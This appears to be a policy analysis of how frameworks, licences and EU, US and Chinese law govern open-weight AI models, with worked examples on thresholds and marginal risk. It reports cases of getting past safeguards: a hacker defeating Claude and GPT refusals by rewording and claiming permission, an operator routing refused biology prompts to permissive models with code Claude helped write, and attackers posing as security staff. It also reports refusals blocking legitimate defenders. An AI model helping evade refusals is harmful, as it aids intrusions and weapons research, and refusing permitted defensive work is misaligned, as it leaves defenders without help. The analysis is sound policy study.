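A developer's framework can only partly address misuse of open-weight models. No framework can enable a developer to monitor private copies or switch them off. But it can govern the developer's decision to publish the weights as firmly as it governs the release of a closed model. It can require the developer to test the model with malicious fine-tuning, give defenders early access, or release only a smaller version.

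A framework or usage policy can also require developers to monitor their own hosted services. Such a rule at DeepSeek would have applied to the operator in Zhuhai that Unit 42 described, even though the model's weights were public.

A licence can extend some rules to downloaded copies of a model. Meta's Llama licences ban uses such as fraud and hacking, which gives Meta grounds to sue a company that breaks them. CopyCop, the Russian network that ran its own Llama-based models, had little reason to fear a lawsuit. The terms could have more effect on hosting companies, which have customers, assets and a public address. However, DeepSeek and Z.ai have released major models under the MIT licence, which places no restrictions on use.

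Since a developer can't take back a release, its framework has to account for everything people might later do with the model, including training it further and running it in new harnesses.

Even a strict framework for open-weight models would probably permit the releases that matter most to ordinary fraud and propaganda, because models like CopyCop's are far below any threshold for severe harm. For these uses, the high thresholds limit the frameworks more than developers' loss of control after download does.

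### European law

The EU's AI Act applies to open-weight developers, including foreign ones that make a model available in the EU. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train a model. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

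Training compute is a rough measure of danger. A standard estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses for each token and by the number of training tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A hypothetical model with 750 billion parameters that used 40 billion per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Later training counts towards the total and could push the model over the threshold, and the Commission could designate it even if it stayed below.

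The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, chosen with the developer's method of distributing the model in mind. One example it gives is keeping the weights private at first. The code covers hacking and harmful manipulation. OpenAI includes both in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators, although it had dropped persuasion from its own framework a year earlier. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but those that don't sign must still comply. Mistral was among the first signatories, and Meta declined to sign.

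The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A withdrawal could remove the official download and affect European hosting companies, but existing copies would remain. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result generally doesn't take on the developer's duties, because the Commission's guidelines normally transfer them only when a modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

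### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. The hypothetical model above would need to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to cross that threshold. For covered models, releasing weights counts as deployment, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying.

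The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new model when they release it. Alibaba and Meta are above that threshold, but Z.ai probably isn't. Before its stock-market listing, it reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million), less than a tenth of the threshold.

SB 53 doesn't ban dangerous releases. It focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acts without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's operators approved each major stage of their intrusions, so a similar campaign might fall outside the definition even if the model did most of the work. A series of small thefts would also fall below the thresholds.

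SB 53 also affects how a closed developer could loosen its rules. A large developer that materially changes its published framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public could learn of a change after it has taken effect. Where legal requirements differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic addresses them in separate documents, so a breach of its voluntary commitments on competitors wouldn't necessarily breach California law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy.

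New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. Like SB 53, it can require a large open-weight developer to explain its precautions, but it doesn't regulate what people do with the weights.

### Chinese rules

China's main rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering such a service there. The rules cover the public services that Z.ai and DeepSeek run, but not a copy of their models' weights on a server in another country.

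The rules are stricter for a developer's own service, including access through an API. A company that discovers a user breaking the law must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. DeepSeek would therefore have had to act if it had discovered what the operator in Unit 42's case was doing, but the published account doesn't show that it knew.

A government-backed Chinese AI safety framework from September 2025 covers the misuse of open-source models, but it isn't binding. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for weaknesses. Neither document sets a level of hacking ability at which a company must keep a model's weights private.

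### US proposals on Chinese models

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would have restricted Chinese AI. Senator Josh Hawley's bill to separate American and Chinese AI development would have banned imports of AI technology from China, which could have covered model weights. The No Adversarial AI Act would only have stopped federal agencies from using models from China and other rival states. Neither had become law by the end of that year.

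In 2026, Anthropic's proposals focused on the most advanced developers rather than on where a model comes from. thezvi describes a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden significant parts of state law, possibly including parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill's critics thought it would make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, then outlined legislation based on risk assessments, audits, embedded outside evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei favours coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. His outline is an early proposal, not a bill before Congress.

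Restrictions on Chinese model weights would mostly affect people who obey them. An import ban could stop American companies, including Hugging Face, from hosting GLM or DeepSeek models. That would make the models less convenient for some criminals in the United States, but it would also take them away from defenders such as Hugging Face's security team. It would do little to stop the Chinese-speaking operators in the known hacking cases, who could get the same models at home.

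## Whether thresholds still reduce risk when an open alternative exists

When a closed model crosses a threshold, the resulting safeguards and access limits prevent harm only if the people they shut out can't do the same thing with a model they download.

### The value of a few months

Tom Uren, who writes the Risky Biz newsletter, argued in June 2026 that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, by putting less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and company systems.

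Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research obtained his working files and found that he gave vague instructions and let the AI supply most of the technique. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. But he used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are closed. In more than 1,000 sessions the two models flagged ten requests between them, and he got past every refusal by rewording the request and stressing that he had permission. The case is better evidence that the closed developers' controls were weak than that open models have made strong controls useless.

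Restrictions that work can still reduce harm temporarily. Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting a new closed model prevents 80 breaches a month until an open-weight model catches up, and none afterwards. The restriction would prevent 400 breaches if catching up took five months, and 160 if it took two.

Defenders can prevent more breaches by fixing software during the lag. If they fix a tenth of the flaws behind those breaches each month, half are gone after five months, and attackers who then get the open model cause 40 breaches a month instead of 80. Over the following year, that prevents another 480 breaches, more than the delay itself prevents. With a two-month lag, defenders fix only a fifth of the flaws, which prevents another 192 breaches over the following year.

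The extra 480 and 192 are right only if nobody would have fixed the flaws without the head start. Defenders would also have had the model if the developer had released it to everyone at once. If they fixed flaws at the same pace in either case until none remained, the five-month lag would prevent 320 breaches in total and the two-month lag 152, because the fixes would have stopped some of the breaches in those months anyway. The real benefit probably lies between these estimates, since a programme like Project Glasswing pays for work that many maintainers might not otherwise do.

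When attackers switch to weaker models, the benefit shrinks further. If older open models already let them carry out 30 of the 80 monthly breaches, the restriction prevents 50 a month, or 250 over five months, before counting any fixes.

Governments may be able to lengthen the lag. In a July 2026 post published by Anthropic, Amodei argues that Chinese developers stay within a few months of the US frontier partly through large-scale distillation. He wants action against distillation and tighter controls on chip exports. In the example, each extra month of lag would prevent up to 80 more breaches. But an American company could end the lag just as quickly by publishing equally capable weights.

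The same issue of Uren's newsletter contains a good argument for temporary measures. It describes Operation Endgame, in which police from several countries have shut down services that distribute malware. They disrupted one, Bumblebee, in May 2024, but it was back by October. Another, Rhadamanthys, gained customers as police closed its rivals, until they closed it too. Uren still considers the operations worthwhile, because criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods and grew more suspicious of each other. A developer could defend a few months' delay in much the same way. But the comparison no longer holds once weights are public, because police can shut down a malware service again, while nobody can recall every copy of a model.

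### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

A developer might accept that restrictions delay attackers and still want thresholds to count only marginal risk. If a free model already gives attackers an ability, strict safeguards on a new model with the same ability inconvenience honest users and prevent little. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports a version of this approach for dangers that AI worsens rather than creates, such as cyberattacks. It recommends measuring the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

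Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose attackers achieve 100 breaches a month and five releases in a row each raise the existing risk by 10%.

| Release | Breaches a month | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
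| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |

A rule that allows any release adding 10% or less would permit all five, but a rule that caps the total at 25% above the original level would stop the third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers also struggle to estimate how much risk a release adds.

The baseline can rise even without competitors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists several baselines that developers use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, rivals' models and the company's own previous model. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor could produce the whole 61% increase by itself. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires them to pose no more risk than the current state of the art, so the total can't rise through a series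 of small permitted increases.

The problem gets worse if each developer expects the others to be reckless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework for tolerating a level of risk that depends partly on what other companies do. Williams and colleagues point out that matching a rival's weaker safeguards can increase harm even when attackers gain nothing. For instance, a chatbot that gives bad health advice causes more accidents as more people use it.

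*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept of marginal risk as a way to justify unacceptable risks. An example similar to one in the post's discussion shows how the concept can mislead. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, it would still be 96%. Each could therefore truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points to the risk.

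A fixed baseline avoids this, but it doesn't remove the risk from models that other developers have already released. After the fifth release in the table, risk is 61% higher whatever a closed developer does with its own equally capable model. A fixed baseline would correctly classify that model as dangerous, yet strict safeguards on it might prevent very few of the 61 extra breaches. A closed developer therefore needs the marginal comparison to estimate what a particular safeguard will prevent. The fixed baseline matters more for a developer about to publish weights, because the release permanently raises the level of risk that everyone else will treat as normal.

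Some industries set absolute limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation rules under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers can't yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe nearly that precisely, so they base their thresholds on a model's capabilities instead.

Z.ai had published no threshold when it released GLM-5.3. It has since written the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework recommends treating open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, partly because once one team has tampered with a model, everyone else can use that copy.

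But the framework also bases the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models that exceed the frontier should get the most intensive testing, while those well below it need only lighter measures. If closed models keep improving, a future model as capable as GLM-5.3 could therefore qualify for lighter measures without being any safer. The framework partly addresses this by having developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their thresholds.

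### What the controls cost defenders

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best-known case of safeguards hindering a defender. After AI agents broke into part of its systems, the company wanted to use its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They were to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant submitting genuine attack commands and malicious code to a model. The company tried closed models first, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), did in hours what would usually take days.

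Fortune (2026) reports that a victim of OpenAI's agents turned to a Chinese open-weight model because Anthropic's safeguards blocked its investigation. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, concluded that American models should not be limited on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he also cited 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 fixed after models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused. His argument is strongest for routine defensive work, where a refusal delays the defender but an attacker can switch to another model.

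Hugging Face drew a milder conclusion, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware, which also avoids sending stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside company.

GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation despite lagging behind the best closed models. Reconstructing a past attack is probably easier than developing a new one. The case is a good reason to let defenders keep capable open-weight models, but weak evidence that they need the weights of the most capable models as soon as those models exist.

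Verified access, as in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, is one way to make restrictions hamper defenders less. It lets the developer consider who is asking as well as what they ask, which helps with Uren's objection that criminal hacking and legitimate security work look the same unless the user's intent is known. Suppose that refusals hamper defenders enough to let through 20 extra breaches a month. The restriction's net benefit then falls from 80 to 60 breaches prevented a month. Verified access could prevent some of those 20 while the restriction still prevents the 80.

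Hugging Face would presumably have qualified for verified access, but it would have needed approval before the attack, because the attackers spread through its systems over a weekend. Small businesses and volunteer software maintainers may not realise they need approval until someone attacks them. Developers could approve the firms that small victims call for help, though those victims would still have to share their data. Attackers will also try to get verified, so developers would still need to monitor verified accounts. GTG-1002 posed as security staff, and a stolen account with fewer restrictions would be worth more than an ordinary one.

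### What a developer can see

The developer of a hosted model can notice misuse that its safeguards missed, or learn more about misuse that they blocked. For example, the biology section of Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic believed the researchers were in countries it doesn't serve. It doesn't claim that they intended harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

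In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found that the request came through an unauthorised platform serving dozens of life scientists. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays that hid the users' location, and informed the authorities and other AI companies.

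The operator returned within days. Claude's refusals had annoyed the platform's customers, so the operator had already built a system that sent refused prompts to a competitor's model. The operator now modified it to send biology prompts to more permissive models. This is clearer evidence of displacement than any of the hacking cases, because the operator's software switched models whenever Claude was likely to refuse. Anthropic doesn't say whether the substitute models had open weights.

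Anthropic could follow these events only because the platform still used Claude for other tasks. Claude wrote much of the code that diverted the prompts and edited some of the research documents. Anthropic inferred from this work that the project had gone beyond a proposal. If the operator had moved everything to a self-hosted model, Anthropic would have learned none of this and could not have warned anyone.

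In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models restricted the researcher to two of its weakest, which the company estimates provided mostly clerical help. The refusals limited Claude's help but also gave the researcher a reason to leave. An open-weight model with weaker refusals and more knowledge of biology might have given better help without anyone monitoring its use.

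Blocking fewer requests to keep such users in view would be risky because the developer would then be providing the dangerous help itself. It could instead give only limited help while it investigates, as happened by accident in the bird flu case. That works as long as the user prefers the weaker closed model to the open alternatives.

Developers of closed models can't always see how their models are used either. The grant applicants' platform reached Claude through a service that keeps no record of what users write. In a third case, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete application for poxvirus research in about an hour, and the classifiers didn't block it. The classifiers also let through most of the work on toxins in the remaining two cases, by design, because the same research could lead to new medicines.

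According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it can't show how many dangerous users Anthropic stopped. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions gives a better idea of the work involved. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science, and someone still had to pick out the worrying ones.

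CBS News notes that Anthropic was able to make the biology disclosure partly because it controls its closed system. When users run a model themselves, investigators may still find traces elsewhere. In the same report, Anthropic describes a Chinese military researcher who ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Anthropic knew about the self-hosted model because the researcher connected it to software that Claude was helping to build.

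### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

These disagreements became a public dispute in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces an industry letter dated July 24 and signed by more than 200 organisations. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that nobody can reliably trace modified versions. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

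Amodei replied a few days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop criminals. He proposed mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

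Neither side wants a ban, and the letter also endorses rigorous evaluation. They differ mainly over how much evidence a regulator needs before acting. The letter's standard suits closed models better than the open ones it defends, because a regulator can wait for a closed model to cause demonstrated harm and then order tighter controls. By the time an open-weight model causes harm, people have already downloaded copies that nobody can recall.

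Amodei's proposal leaves open what counts as passing. For example, a regulator who knows a model's score for building exploits would still need a threshold to decide whether to allow its release. The regulator would have to choose between a fixed baseline and one that includes models people can already download.

The same test could also be stricter for open-weight developers in practice. If a closed model failed, its developer could add classifiers and submit the whole service again. An open-weight model should have to pass with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. Z.ai and Concordia AI also recommend testing for the worst that someone could do with the weights. The stricter requirement seems justified, because open-weight developers can't correct a mistake after release.

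The timing of tests also matters. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and the much more capable GLM-5.3 about two months apart, so a six-monthly test could easily come after a dangerous release. Testing before each release avoids this, but only if foreign developers take part. Amodei acknowledges that effective testing would need the Chinese government's cooperation, and thinks it might agree to limited measures against biological weapons because they would be in its own interest.

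Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and Hugging Face and Meta depend on open releases in other ways. Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, and Lambert's Interconnects AI both signed the letter. Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells access to closed models and would benefit if regulation slowed its open competitors. Sacks has accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

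OpenAI's position is harder to explain by its interests alone. It signed the letter and has released open weights, but Axios reports that it has also joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI says it wants a national framework for evaluating such models but has not explained how that would work.

### Different thresholds for different harms

How much a delay helps depends on whether open-weight models are already good enough for the crime and how quickly defenders can use the extra time.

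| Harm | Are free models good enough? | How fast defenders can respond | What a five-month lead gives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud | Often, including older models | Slowly, through banks, phone companies and platforms | Almost nothing, because attackers already have the models |
| Frontier hacking | For many ordinary attacks, less so for the hardest | Weeks or months for many software flaws | Time to fix widely used software |
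| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Years | A small part of the time they need |

A lower threshold would do little to reduce mass fraud. To work, it would have to cover models that people downloaded years ago, and a developer that restricted a new model because it can write persuasive messages would mostly inconvenience its customers. Account bans can still slow down novices, but otherwise prevention depends on the companies that carry the calls and transfer the money.

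The threshold for hacking needs to move as frontier models improve. An attack like the one from Addis Ababa no longer requires the newest model, so preventing it is similar to preventing fraud. The newest abilities are different because defenders can use a lead of several months to fix flaws before most attackers can find them. A developer could give defenders access first, then relax the restrictions on a particular ability only once an equally capable open-weight model is available. It would keep monitoring whether or not it had relaxed the restrictions.

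Delay alone helps much less with biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. If defenders need three years and an open-weight model catches up in five months, society is exposed for 31 months. A software flaw that takes two months to fix would be patched before the open-weight model caught up. A biology threshold therefore has to keep dangerous abilities out of public weights for much longer, which one careful company can't do alone. Filtering the training data is a more promising safeguard here than it is for hacking.

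High displacement is also a weaker reason to drop biological safeguards. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by one in 100,000 if nobody could switch models. That would prevent an average of 100 deaths a year. At a displacement rate of 90%, the safeguard would still prevent an average of ten.

Those figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities. Making a weapon also takes laboratory skill and materials that a model can't supply. Anthropic stresses that its five cases aren't evidence of an imminent threat. Strict safeguards hold back medical research too. For the most advanced biology, Anthropic has concluded that classifiers can't separate good uses from bad ones well enough, and that only programmes for trusted users would be safe.
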